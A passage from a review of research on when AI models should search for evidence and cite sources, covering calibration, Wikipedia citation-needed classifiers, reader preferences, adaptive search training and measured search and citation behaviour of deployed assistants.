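*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into groups by confidence. When the researchers combined repeated answers with stated confidence, this kind of extra training cut the gap from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on questions like those used in training, and from 30.5 to 18.2 points on other kinds of question.

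That is a large improvement, and probably enough for low-stakes claims with a threshold of 40 percent, but it isn't nearly enough for a threshold of 2 percent. An assistant whose confidence is typically off by 18 points, or even by 10, can't tell a claim with a 1 percent risk from one with a 5 percent risk. Error rates this low are also hard to measure from the outside, because a model that is wrong 1 percent of the time has about a 13 percent chance of answering 200 questions in a row correctly. The rule therefore requires the most precise estimates for the claims where a mistake would do the most harm.

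### Confident where it is wrong

If a model were too confident mainly on the kinds of claims it most often gets wrong, the assistant would leave out evidence where readers needed it most. That would be much worse than random errors in confidence, which would be a nuisance.

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) compared models with people on yes-or-no questions that required reasoning. Both gave the probability that each of their answers was right. The models grew more overconfident as they became less certain, far more so than the people did. GPT-4o and o1, the more advanced models, were more accurate when they were sure of an answer, but their overconfidence also rose more steeply as their certainty fell.

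*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) seems to suggest the opposite. It tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The weaker models were overconfident, while the stronger ones were better calibrated or even underconfident. The results don't necessarily conflict, because this study compares models with each other, while the other compares a model's answers on easy and hard questions. A model can be better calibrated than others overall and still be overconfident on hard questions.

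Part of the trouble is that a model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to its risk of error. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small assistants, with 3 to 9 billion weights, that claim nearly full confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better, so a developer with access to those probabilities could use them to judge the risk of error.

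Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that models can give a false answer with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. The pattern was consistent across models and sets of questions. Better reporting of confidence wouldn't help with these errors, and an assistant that offers evidence only when its confidence is low will assert them without evidence.

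The objection is right about an assistant that relies only on the model's own confidence. It also weakens OpenAI's and Anthropic's guidance, since an overconfident model can't convey the right amount of doubt.

### Signals from the claim itself

An assistant can also use signals other than the model's confidence, such as how recent an event is or what kind of fact is involved. A developer who has tested a model on founding years can use the share it got wrong as the starting estimate of *p* for every founding year, however sure the model seems. That share would include confident errors like those Simhi and colleagues describe.

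How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy also depends on the kind of question. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on mathematics. Flash-Lite was most overconfident on spatial questions and on the wording of books, but even it was slightly underconfident about the facts nobody could know. A developer who knew this could correct the model's confidence separately for each kind of question.

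These signals are crude because a category includes both easy and hard cases, but a developer can combine the category's error rate with the model's own signals. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model's repeated answers agree 90 percent of the time when it is right and 30 percent of the time when it is wrong. If it gets 40 percent of founding years wrong, the risk of error is about 18 percent when its answers agree and 82 percent when they don't. If it gets 1 percent of capitals wrong, the risks are about 0.3 and 7 percent. When its answers disagree, an assistant with a 40 percent threshold should look up a founding year but could still assert a capital.

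An assistant can round a number instead of citing a source for it. OpenAI tells the assistant to use round figures and ranges when it is unsure of a quantity. If a user asks how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, the assistant may answer "over 100" or "100-150", but OpenAI marks a flat "127" as a violation. Rounding lowers *p*, and the reader loses almost nothing. It helps less with a founding year, because someone who asks for the year probably wants the exact one.

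The wording of a claim can also show that a mistake would be serious, even when the model is very likely right. Medication doses and accusations against named people are easy to recognise, so a developer could require a source for every such claim, whatever the model's confidence. The teacher would then get a link for the paracetamol limit, and the developer wouldn't have to know whether the risk of error was 1 percent or 0.1 percent.

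## Can models learn which claims need a source?

A developer can write rules by hand for medication doses and accusations, but most claims don't fall into such obvious categories. The alternative is to train a model on examples of claims that do and don't need a source. Researchers have taken most of their examples from Wikipedia, whose volunteer editors have made this decision sentence by sentence for two decades.

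### Wikipedia's rule

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that a reliable published source exist for everything in an article, even if the editor is certain that it is true. But an editor only has to cite that source, with a marker next to the sentence, for:

- quotations;
- material that someone has challenged;
- material that someone is likely to challenge;
- contentious statements about people who are living or recently died.

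On Wikipedia, whoever adds a statement is responsible for citing it. If it has no source, another editor may delete it or tag it "citation needed", but editors should delete unsourced contentious claims about living people at once. If the assistant's answer to the teacher were a Wikipedia article, editors would have to delete the unsourced sentence about the previous mayor.

Wikipedia's "Likely to be challenged" essay, which explains the policy but isn't itself a rule, takes "likely" to mean a greater-than-even chance. This is a test of disputability with a number attached, but the number doesn't suit an assistant. A Wikipedia sentence may have thousands of readers, and a single objection counts as a challenge. If each of 1,000 readers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of objecting, the chance that at least one will is about 63 percent. An assistant's sentence usually has one reader. If the assistant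 cited only what she was more likely than not to challenge, it would hardly ever cite anything. (With the invented figures used earlier for the decision rule, a 25 percent chance of doubt was enough.)

The exemption for obvious facts is informal and comes from an essay that Wikipedia editors began in 2007, "You don't need to cite that the sky is blue", reprinted as The Signpost's *Yes, the sky is blue* (2022). The essay mentions an editor who demanded a citation for the fact that most people have five digits on each hand. It criticizes editors who ask for sources because they dislike a statement rather than because they doubt it, and others who put dozens of "citation needed" tags on one article. So a tag shows that somebody objected to a sentence, but the objection may have had little to do with whether the sentence was true.

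### How editors' decisions became training labels

In *Citation Needed*, Redi, Morgan and colleagues (2019) set out to train a model to find sentences that need a citation and give the reason. At the time, more than 350,000 articles in the English Wikipedia had at least one "citation needed" tag. Editors can enter a reason when they add a tag, so the researchers analysed over 200,000 of these entries. Many were about something else, such as a broken link or the date of the tag.

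"Citation Needed" (Redi et al., 2019) lists eight reasons for citing a source and five for not citing one, based on Wikipedia's written guidance and the explanations of 36 editors. Reasons for citing include that the sentence contains a quotation, a statistic, a controversial claim or a detail of someone's private life. Reasons for not citing include that the sentence is common knowledge ("established historical or observable facts"), describes the plot of the book or film the article is about, or repeats something the article cites elsewhere.

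The researchers built three sets of training examples, and only one used the tags. The other two relied on existing citations. For these, the researchers labeled a sentence as needing a citation if it had one, and as not needing one if it stood in a paragraph without any citations. One of these two sets came from 5,260 featured articles, which editors have chosen as Wikipedia's best.

On featured articles, the model scored 0.904 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Individual editors who judged sentences from such articles, with the citation markers removed, scored 0.766. They found nearly all the sentences that had citations, but also wanted citations for many that had none. The scoring counted those requests as mistakes because it treated the published article as correct. The model was therefore better than a single editor at predicting where a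 finished article has citations, which isn't quite the same task as identifying the sentences that need them.

The model's predictions partly reflected page layout. In featured articles, the strongest predictor was whether the sentence came from the opening section (a correlation of −0.62). Words such as "say" and "underline" were much weaker predictors, with correlations of about 0.1. By custom, editors leave the opening largely uncited because it summarises material that they source further down. An assistant gains nothing from learning this custom, since a false claim does as much damage in the first paragraph as in the fifth. The model also failed outside Wikipedia. It tended to label all sentences from political debates as needing no source, including some that fact-checkers had marked as worth checking.

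*CiteWorth* (Wright and Augenstein, 2021) applied the same idea to scientific papers, labelling each sentence by whether it cited an outside source. Its examples covered ten fields, according to *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025). A model that read the whole paragraph beat one that read single sentences by 5 F1 points (on a scale of 100), so whether a sentence needs a source depends partly on the sentences around it. But scientists also cite earlier work to give credit and to show what their research builds on, and a model trained on their papers learns those habits too.

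### Current classifiers

The Wikimedia Foundation now uses a model on Wikipedia to identify claims that need a source. By September 2025, more than 550,000 English articles had statements tagged as needing a citation, and people were making about six edits per second across all of Wikipedia. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that takes about 0.02 seconds per sentence on ordinary processors. The team trained it on 100,000 sentences from featured articles in five languages and tested it in ten.

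Half of the test sentences had citations, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The version in service was right 68 percent of the time. The 2019 model was right 59 percent of the time on the English part of the test, far below its earlier score. The new test is probably harder because it includes uncited sentences from paragraphs that do have citations. An editor may have left such a sentence without a citation because the footnote on the next one covers both. Four general-purpose models from the Llama and Mistral families, which were given instructions but not trained for the task, were right 52 to 57 percent of the time.

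Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues (2026) covered 18 languages in *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages*. They labelled sentences as Redi and colleagues did, except that they counted every sentence in a paragraph with a citation as needing one. They trained small models on 5,000 sentences in each language and compared them with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received only instructions and sometimes a few examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the trained models and for the prompts that worked best on average. Guessing would again score 50.

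| Model | English | German | Average of 18 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, trained | 88.7 | 64.7 | 71.3 |
| Llama 8B, trained | 89.7 | 66.0 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 80.6 | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 82.0 | 54.0 | 61.6 |

The German scores show how much of the task is guessing local habits. German editors often list their literature at the end of an article without attaching it to particular sentences, so a German sentence without a footnote may need a source as much as an English sentence with a footnote. In a typical featured article in German, only 23 percent of sentences have a citation, compared with 40 to 57 percent in the other nine languages that Baigutanova and colleagues examined.

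Nobody labelled any of these sentences as common knowledge. The category appears only in a longer version of the instructions, which lists most of Redi and colleagues' reasons and tells the model that "well-known or widely established facts" need no citation. When the models saw no examples, the longer instructions raised GPT-5.2's score in English from 75.0 to 80.6 percent but slightly lowered the average across all languages, from 58.3 to 57.9 percent. That drop was larger when the models saw examples. Stating the exemption evidently didn't show the models where editors apply it.

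Quaremba and colleagues also tested the trained Llama model on ordinary articles in six languages, using about 100 sentences per language. Many of the uncited sentences should have had a source, so the researchers corrected the labels by hand. The corrected labels marked 86 to 98 percent of the sentences as needing a citation, depending on the language. The model classified 87 percent of the sentences correctly in English and 65 to 72 percent in the other languages.

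The researchers conclude that the model works well on ordinary articles. But a program that always answered "citation needed" would have misjudged only one more sentence than the model in English, and would have done much better in each of the other languages. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, since half its training examples were cited and half were not, and a developer could adjust it to flag more sentences. Still, when people carefully applied Wikipedia's rule to ordinary encyclopedia sentences, they judged that nearly all of them needed a source, so the well-known exemption for obvious claims, such as that the sky is blue, matters less than its fame suggests, at least in an encyclopedia.

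### What readers want sources for

Editors work on Wikipedia for years and learn its customs, while most people who use an assistant have never edited an article. For the comparison of sentence pairs described earlier, Ando and Harada asked ordinary readers instead. They drew 6,000 sentences from a collection that Wikipedia editors had tagged for various faults, with 750 in each of eight categories:

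- missing information, such as who or when;
- errors copied exactly from a source (marked "sic");
- doubtful or disputed statements;
- vague wording;
- one-sided statements;
- medical claims;
- jargon;
- unclear writing.

Each pair combined sentences from two of these categories. The 402 annotators judged 3,000 pairs. The researchers then removed pairs containing something that wasn't a sentence, which left 2,596. Eleven models then judged the same pairs.

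The eleven models' agreement with people ranged from 50.0 percent (Llama 1B, no better than chance) to 62.7 percent (DeepSeek). GPT-5 reached 61.2 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 61.5 percent. These figures are hard to judge because only one person saw each pair. If people would split 65 to 35 on a typical pair, even a perfect model of their preferences could match a randomly chosen person only 65 percent of the time, and DeepSeek would be close to that limit. If they would split 90 to 10, all eleven models did badly. A second annotator for each pair would have helped show how often people agree.

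As a rough baseline, someone who knew only the categories of the two sentences, and always chose the category that people chose more often, would have matched the annotators about 57 percent of the time. The better models must therefore have learned a little about the individual sentences too.

Ando and Harada then looked at three kinds of sentence on which the models and people differed. The table shows how often people and models chose each kind. It includes GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and, in each column, the model furthest from people.

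| Who chose | Tagged "citation needed" | Contains a number | Names a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58.7% | 61.9% | 51.7% |
| Llama 70B | 74.8% | 57.7% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Small | 64.5% | 48.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5 | 68.6% | 61.6% | 48.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.1% | 61.0% | 51.2% |

The paper reports these gaps relative to the human rate. Llama 70B chose sentences tagged "citation needed" 27.4 percent more often than people did, which is a difference of 16 percentage points. Mistral Small chose sentences with numbers 22.6 percent less often, and Llama 70B chose sentences with personal names 20.1 percent less often. (The paper's introduction attributes the largest excess on tagged sentences to a closed model, but in its results the two largest belong to Llama 70B and DeepSeek, whose weights are public.)

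Ando and Harada think the models favour tagged sentences because their training data contained so many of them, with their tags. That is plausible, but the group also includes sentences tagged "medical citation needed". A model that strongly favoured medical text would also choose these often, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

The shortfall on names and numbers matters more for an assistant, because readers can't easily spot a wrong number, and a false accusation harms the person named. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 came close to people on numbers, and Claude also came close on names, so not all large models have this fault.

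### Training on readers' preferences

The researchers next tried to bring five of the models closer to people with direct preference optimization. This method trains a model on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred, and adjusts its weights to make the preferred response more probable relative to the other. Unlike older methods of training on human preferences, it doesn't need a separate model to score the responses.

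After training on 1,206 pairs, the models' agreement with people on 1,288 test pairs rose by an average of 5.76 percent, again relative to where each model started. Llama 1B improved by 11.8 percent, Mistral Large by 9.7 and Llama 3B by 9.1, while Mistral Small fell by 0.2 percent and Llama 70B by 1.6. Llama 1B started at chance, so its gain takes it to roughly 56 percent. It could have reached that level by learning only which categories people prefer, and nothing about particular sentences.

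Even matching readers perfectly on this test wouldn't enable a model to decide when to cite. The annotators had to choose one sentence from every pair, even when they may have thought that both needed a source or that neither did. Their answers therefore rank sentences but don't establish how high a sentence must rank to need a citation.

People's choices also didn't track how doubtful a claim was. They chose medical sentences about 63 percent of the time, averaged over the other categories, but chose sentences that editors had tagged as dubious or disputed only about 49 percent of the time. Apart from medical claims and vague ones (about 44 percent), every category was between 47 and 52 percent. An experienced editor had found a problem in each of the dubious sentences, but readers without that experience apparently didn't notice or didn't mind. An assistant trained on these preferences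 would give sources for health claims, which is sensible, but it wouldn't learn to flag statements that are likely to be false.

### Three different lessons

Classifiers trained on Wikipedia learn where editors have put citations. Ando and Harada's models learned what readers prefer. A developer could also train a model on its own errors, so that it looks for evidence on the kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

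Training a model to match editors' judgements, readers' judgements or its own record of errors can give different answers about whether the same claim needs a source. An editor would want a source for the founding year of Eliot, Maine, because few people know it. Readers might want one too, since the sentence contains a number. But a model that recalls 1810 every time doesn't need to look it up, while a model that guesses does. Editors' and readers' judgements don't depend on which assistant makes the claim, whereas errors are specific to each model and can change whenever its developer retrains it.

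The paracetamol limit is the opposite case. Readers particularly want sources for medical claims, and Wikipedia's policy calls for special care with them, but a model that learns from its errors when to search would learn that it doesn't need to search for a dose it always gets right.

Researchers have tried training models on editors' decisions since at least 2019, and in 2026 some tried training them on readers' preferences. Since 2025, several groups have used models' own errors to train them to decide when to search or admit ignorance, but not when to show the reader a citation.

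### Training a model to search when it would be wrong

Developers usually train a model to search by giving it a search tool and rewarding it for right answers. This teaches it to search all the time. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Search-R1, an existing model trained this way, and found that it searched on every question, including the roughly 28 percent it could have answered from memory. A version trained without a search tool never searched and got 27.6 percent right, compared with 39.4 percent for Search-R1.

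Subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for each search can teach a model to skip searches it needs. When Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SAAS*, the model's accuracy fell below that of the model trained without a penalty, and training collapsed after about 250 steps. A model avoids the penalty whether it skips a search because it knows the answer or because it is guessing.

Lin and colleagues instead separated the decision to search from the work of answering. Their method has these steps:

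1. Train the model to answer questions both with and without search, with a reward for each right answer.
2. Ask it each training question several times with search switched off, and record the share of right answers.
3. If that share reaches a set threshold, label the question as one the model can answer from memory. Otherwise, label it as one that needs a search.
4. Train the model to predict the label, after reasoning about it in words.

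The trained model first judges whether it can answer a question without searching, then either answers or searches. In tests on small models, mostly with 3 billion weights, this method made better decisions about when to search than rival selective-search methods, but it was slightly less accurate than always searching. The written reasoning also shows developers the model's explanation for skipping a search, although a convincing explanation doesn't prove that the model was right.

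The share of wrong answers in the second step estimates the error risk, *p* in the earlier decision rule. This estimate comes from checking the model's answers, not from its reported confidence, so a confident mistake counts as much as any other during training. That avoids part of the problem with relying on calibration. After training, though, the model has no answer key and has to recognise the kinds of question it used to get wrong.

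Tang and colleagues compare a model's attempts at a question with search off and search on, and update the comparison as the model learns. If enough of the attempts without search are right, every search on that question lowers the model's reward. If all the attempts without search are wrong but some with search succeed, only searches beyond the smallest number that led to a right answer are penalized. If the comparison is unclear, there is no penalty. The penalty applies only when the final answer is fully correct, and it starts only after the model has learned to search well.

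Updating the comparison matters because the questions a model can answer without search change during training. In one training run, the share of such questions rose from 12.7 percent at step 100 to 24.3 percent at step 300, so some labels made at the start would soon have been wrong. A developer would face the same problem with each new version of an assistant.

The finished 7-billion-weight model trained by Tang and colleagues got 48.7 percent of questions right, averaged over seven test sets, with 0.97 searches per question. The most accurate rival, HiPRAG, got 49.8 percent right with 2.19 searches. The same base model got 29.1 percent without search or extra training. The gap between the trained model and HiPRAG was wider on Natural Questions, a set of real queries that people typed into Google, where the trained model got 47.8 percent right and HiPRAG got 56.0 percent. Those queries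 are probably closer to what people ask assistants than the multi-step puzzles in some of the other sets.

*MMSearch-R1* (2025) trained a model that answers questions about images. After training, the model answered substantially more questions correctly without searching, and it searched mainly when the subject was unfamiliar or obscure. *BAPO* (2026) deals with questions that a model can't answer even with search. Search models trained only to give correct answers almost never answer "I don't know", so *BAPO* rewards that answer, but only when the question is beyond the model's ability.

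### From searching to citing

These methods use the same penalties and thresholds for every question. Of the factors in the decision rule, they account for how likely an error is and, in Tang and colleagues' version, whether a search would correct it, but not how much harm it would do. Getting a drug dose wrong reduces the model's reward as much as misnaming a film's director. A developer could change this by setting a stricter threshold for medical questions.

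The methods also need questions with short answers that a program can grade. But the teacher's request for some basics about the country and the town produced six claims, of which the assistant might know only four. To train a model to cite sources where it tends to make errors, a developer would have to split such answers into claims and check each one against a reliable source. People could do this slowly, or another model could do it quickly but make some mistakes.

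If a product shows citations only after a search, training its model to search less will also remove citations. Once the model had learned to give the paracetamol limit correctly without searching, the teacher would have no source to check it against, even though the training had worked as intended. To prevent this, the developer has to train or program the decision to cite separately from the decision to search.

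Numbers seem a good place to start, because the three targets mostly overlap there. Redi and colleagues list statistics as a reason to cite, readers chose sentences with numbers 62 percent of the time, and models often get founding years wrong. Ando and Harada suggest making assistants more likely to cite when a sentence contains a number or a person's name. A program can find both without training, but it would also cite a source for the arithmetic about eight tablets unless someone wrote an exception.

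## Do models search and cite where they are most likely to be wrong?

The training methods described above come mostly from experiments on small models. The assistants people use already decide when to search, and researchers can check those decisions from outside by switching search off and seeing how the model answers. If an assistant searches mainly on questions it would otherwise get wrong, it roughly follows the risk view, whether or not anyone designed it to. Citations are harder to check this way because researchers have to test each claim separately.

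### What users' own records show

Amani and colleagues paired their controlled test with records of everyday use. They recruited 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, who requested copies of their chat histories, as European data protection law entitles them to do, and donated them. More than four-fifths of the 171,264 donated conversations came from ChatGPT.

In these records, the models searched before only 6.1 percent of replies on ChatGPT, 5.6 percent on Grok, 4.8 percent on DeepSeek and 2.6 percent on Claude. These figures are averages over a period in which searching steadily increased. Models trained to reason step by step searched more often than others on the same platform. Travel, weather and shopping led to many searches, while programming, mathematics and language led to few.

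ChatGPT also searched much more often on travel questions than on health questions. A rule that gave weight to harm might lead to more searches on health, since an out-of-date train time is a smaller problem than a wrong dose. But a lot of health knowledge is stable, and a model may get it right without searching. We can't tell from the records whether ChatGPT searched where it most needed to, because they don't show how it would have answered without searching.

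### The same messages, very different thresholds

The controlled test removes part of this difficulty by giving every model the same 1,000 opening messages. Half of them had originally led ChatGPT to search and half hadn't, so messages likely to prompt a search make up a far larger share of the set than of ordinary use. Search rates ranged from 14 percent for GPT-5.3-chat to 83 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with DeepSeek-v4-flash at 58 percent and Grok-4.3 at 77 percent.

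A company can influence whether a model searches through instructions that the model receives before the user's message. To measure the effect, Amani and colleagues took the search instructions for three OpenAI models from copies that outsiders had extracted and published, then tested each model with each set. The table shows how many of the 1,000 messages led to a search.

| Model | With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions | With GPT-4.1-mini's instructions | With o4-mini's instructions |
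|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

Changing the instructions made a real difference to o4-mini, but changing the model usually mattered more. o4-mini's instructions include the line "err on the side of over-browsing", yet giving them to GPT-5.3-chat added only 29 searches. GPT-5.3-chat's own instructions closely resemble the risk view. They require a search when a mistake about law, money or medicine could have serious consequences, and they recommend one for difficult questions. GPT-5.3-chat still searched less than the other two models under every set of instructions. A developer who wants a different threshold may therefore have to retrain the model rather than just rewrite its instructions.

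### Hard prompts get more searches

The reruns with search disabled also show whether the models had chosen the right messages to search for. Amani and colleagues compared the rerun answers with the answers to messages the model had chosen to answer from memory. On the judge's factuality scale, a 5 meant fully correct, a 4 allowed minor inaccuracies, and a 3 meant that correct and incorrect claims were about equally important.

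| Model | Messages it searched on | Score on those, search disabled | Score on those, with search | Score on messages it left to memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 2.81 | 3.50 | 3.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.41 | 3.29 | 4.36 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.30 | 3.81 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 2.50 | 3.13 | 3.85 |

If they had answered from memory, all four models would have scored about a point lower on the messages where they searched than on the messages where they didn't. The models seem to rank messages reasonably well by the risk of error (*p* in the decision rule), but they apply very different thresholds for when to search.

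Differences in knowledge explain only part of the gap between thresholds. Across both groups of answers from memory, GPT-5.3-chat averaged about 3.8, Claude and Grok about 3.6, and DeepSeek about 3.1. GPT-5.3-chat had the least need to search and searched least. DeepSeek had the greatest need but searched less often than Claude or Grok.

The scores are not very reliable. Amani and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with those of three people on only 30 answers, and on factuality those people agreed with one another barely more than they would by chance (0.005 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random errors would make a difference between two groups of answers harder to detect, though, and are unlikely to create a one-point gap in all four models. A systematic bias could create one, for instance if the judge marked down any answer about recent events.

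*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) uses short questions with definite answers. One set has 783 questions about dated facts from before May 2024, which the models could in principle know. In tests run in August 2026, GPT-5 mini searched on 607 of them. It had answered 40 percent of those correctly with search disabled, compared with about 94 percent of the questions it answered from memory. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 681, and the corresponding figures were 36 and 79 percent.

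Both models searched mostly when they needed to, and searching helped. For GPT-5 mini, searching corrected 246 wrong answers and made 26 right answers wrong. But Haiku was wrong on about a fifth of the questions it chose to answer from memory.

### Searches that models miss

Kale's second set has 288 questions about things that had changed since the models were trained, such as who holds an office now. The four models searched on 87.5 to 93.9 percent of these questions and were wrong whenever they didn't search.

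Models miss some searches because of how the question is worded. In the test by Pathirage and Srijomkwan, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90 percent of the questions about the previous days' news and on only 1 percent of the textbook questions. But more than half of the news questions contained a hint such as "2025" or "recent", and hardly any of the textbook questions did. The two models searched on 98 to 99 percent of the news questions with a hint, but GPT-5 mini searched on only 82 percent of those without one and Grok 4 Fast on 77 percent, although the answers were just as new.

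Mistral Small, a weaker model, searched on 34 percent of the news questions with a hint and 2 percent of those without. On most of the questions it didn't search, it chose the option "not enough information". It apparently had some sign that it didn't know the answer, but it rarely used the tool that could have supplied one. (When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39.)

A word like "recent" is a good reason for a model to search, but claims that are risky for other reasons are a problem because they may have no such cue. The teacher's question about last month's election clearly needs a search. A model is also quite likely to be wrong about when her town was founded, though nothing in the wording of that question signals the need to search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan note that earlier research, including work by Mallen and colleagues from 2023, had already found that looking things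 up helps most with rarely mentioned facts as well as fast-changing ones.

Models tend to search more often when a subject is obscure. In *CIVI*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services, on topics such as eligibility, fees and deadlines. The questions came from government web pages in Canada, the United States and Australia. GPT-5.2 Chat searched on 19 percent of the questions about federal government and 81 percent of those about local government. Every other model showed the same pattern, apart from those that searched on almost every question. This makes sense, because fewer texts describe a particular city's rules than a country's.

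Search rates again varied widely, from 13.5 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to more than 99 percent for three models. For each of the other seven, the researchers compared the model's accuracy on the questions it chose not to search with its accuracy on the whole test when search was disabled. Six were more accurate on the questions they did not search, by 5 to 13 percentage points, while Gemini 3 Flash was about 4 points less accurate.

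A model that skips searching only on easier questions will still make many mistakes if those questions are hard too. Mistral Large 3 had the biggest advantage of the seven models, but it got only 45 percent of its unsearched questions right. GPT-5.4 got 68 percent right. The test was harsher than a normal conversation, because each question had eight options, sometimes with several correct ones, and a model scored only if it chose exactly the right set. Even so, a model that is wrong about a third of the time on benefit rules and deadlines shouldn't answer such questions from memory.

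Liu, Zhong and colleagues then gave each model the right government page for every question it had missed. On average, in 34.5 percent of a model's failures, it hadn't searched but could answer correctly once given the page. Three of the ten models nearly always searched, so they can have had few such failures, and the average for the other seven must be about half. But always searching did not guarantee a high score. Claude Haiku 4.5 always searched and scored lowest, at 45 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro searched on 62 percent of questions and scored highest, at 78 percent. Five volunteers with a search engine and no time limit averaged 93 percent.

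### Searches that don't help

The evidence so far suggests that models search in roughly the right places. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is more critical, although it shares several authors with the study by Amani and colleagues. It treats whether a model needs help and whether a search would help as separate questions. In the decision rule, the first depends on *p* and the second on *q*, the chance that looking for evidence prevents the error.

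One of their tests asked models to describe 500 people, places and other things that came up in real chats. The table gives scores between 0 and 1 for three of the models. The last column shows each model's score when only the better of its two answers for each item is counted, one written with search and one without.

| Model | Never searching | Always searching | Model decides (share searched) | Best choice in hindsight |
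|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 |

GPT-5.5 gained nothing from deciding for itself when to search. The other two models did better than the paper's conclusion might suggest. GPT-OSS-120B would have scored about 0.66 if it had searched on a random 30 percent of the items, so its own choices added 6 points. Qwen's added about 4. The hindsight column is also an unfair target, because the better of two answers is sometimes better by luck, which no model could predict.

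Wu and colleagues also found that searching can make a good answer worse. GPT-OSS-120B gave 150 highly factual answers from memory. When it had to search, 32 percent of those got worse, while 44 percent of its 350 weaker answers improved. A model that searches on nearly everything will therefore make some of its answers to easy questions worse, even as it does better on hard ones.

This may be why search lowered Claude's factuality score in the test by Amani and colleagues. Claude searched on so many messages that it must have already been able to answer many of them well. The score may also have fallen because each extra claim gave the judge another chance to find a mistake. Claude's answers probably contained more claims with search, since its completeness score rose from 3.30 to 3.47.

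Searching can't remove the risk of error on some questions. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no proper answer. The unanswerable questions asked about the future, assumed something false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), or were ambiguous (the capital of Georgia, which could be the country or the American state). With access to search, the models' accuracy on the answerable half rose by 13.3 percentage points, but the share of unanswerable questions on which they rightly held back from answering fell by 7 percentage points.

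Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped by 33 points. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, and one of them improved slightly. Once a model has found some pages, it may answer a question that it should have queried, but this danger is modest for better models.

Six leading models used tools almost as often on school mathematics problems they could usually solve alone as on harder ones. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) counted a problem as easy for a model if the model got it right in at least half of eight attempts without tools. The models used tools an average of 0.53 times on each easy problem and 0.58 times on each hard one. These tools weren't web search, so the result may not carry over. But the wording of these problems gives models few clues about when they need help, so the result fits the idea that models respond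 partly to features of the question, such as dates and obscure names, and only partly to a sense of what they know.

A model's internal activity may indicate that it needs help without affecting what it does. Wu and colleagues trained a small program to read a model's internal activity and predict whether the model needed help. For most of the open models they tested, the program predicted this better than the model did when asked.

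### From questions to claims

An assistant that searches when it should can still fail to provide evidence for the claims most likely to be wrong. To examine this, Amani and colleagues split answers that had used search into separate claims. A judge model compared each claim with the pages the assistant had cited or retrieved, and a judge with web access scored the claim's factuality from 1 to 5. The first four rows of the table come from the donated conversations and the last three from the controlled test.

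| Assistant or model | Supported by the citation next to it | Supported by another citation in the answer | Supported only by an uncited search result | Supported by no retrieved page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.47 | 3.35 | 3.33 | 2.84 |
| Claude | 3.92 | 3.53 | 3.64 | 3.31 |
| Grok | 4.40 | 4.35 | 4.26 | 3.40 |
| DeepSeek | 4.17 | 4.31 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| GPT-5.3-chat | 3.47 | 3.07 | 2.88 | 2.60 |
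| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.00 | 3.08 | 2.94 | 2.66 |
| Grok-4.3 | 3.41 | 3.23 | 3.11 | 2.86 |

At least 15 to 20 percent of the claims had no support in any page the assistant had found. The models presumably produced most of these claims from memory. These unsupported claims scored lowest in every row, though the estimate for Claude's donated conversations is very uncertain, with a margin of error that reaches above all its other scores. The rows aren't comparable because the researchers used different judges for different companies' models.

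The assistant links to sources for claims that are probably true but asserts more doubtful ones without a source, which is the opposite of what it should do under the risk view.

A likely explanation is that models cite the claims for which their search happened to find a source. Suppose the assistant looks up the teacher's town and finds a news report on the election but nothing about the town's history. It links the election result to the report, then adds a founding year from memory. The year has no link because the search found no page about it, and a model probably knows least about towns whose history is hard to find online.

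However, a missing link isn't a reliable warning. In ChatGPT's answers, claims supported only by a page it hadn't cited scored about the same (3.33) as claims supported by a citation elsewhere in the answer (3.35).

*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports how often whole answers were out of date when models had the same search results. Answers based only on the short previews in those results were out of date 6.4 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent when the model had opened a page and cited it. For sports questions put to open models, the figures were 20.2 and 2.1 percent. The models chose which pages to open, so the questions in the two groups may have differed.

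### How far to trust the claim scores

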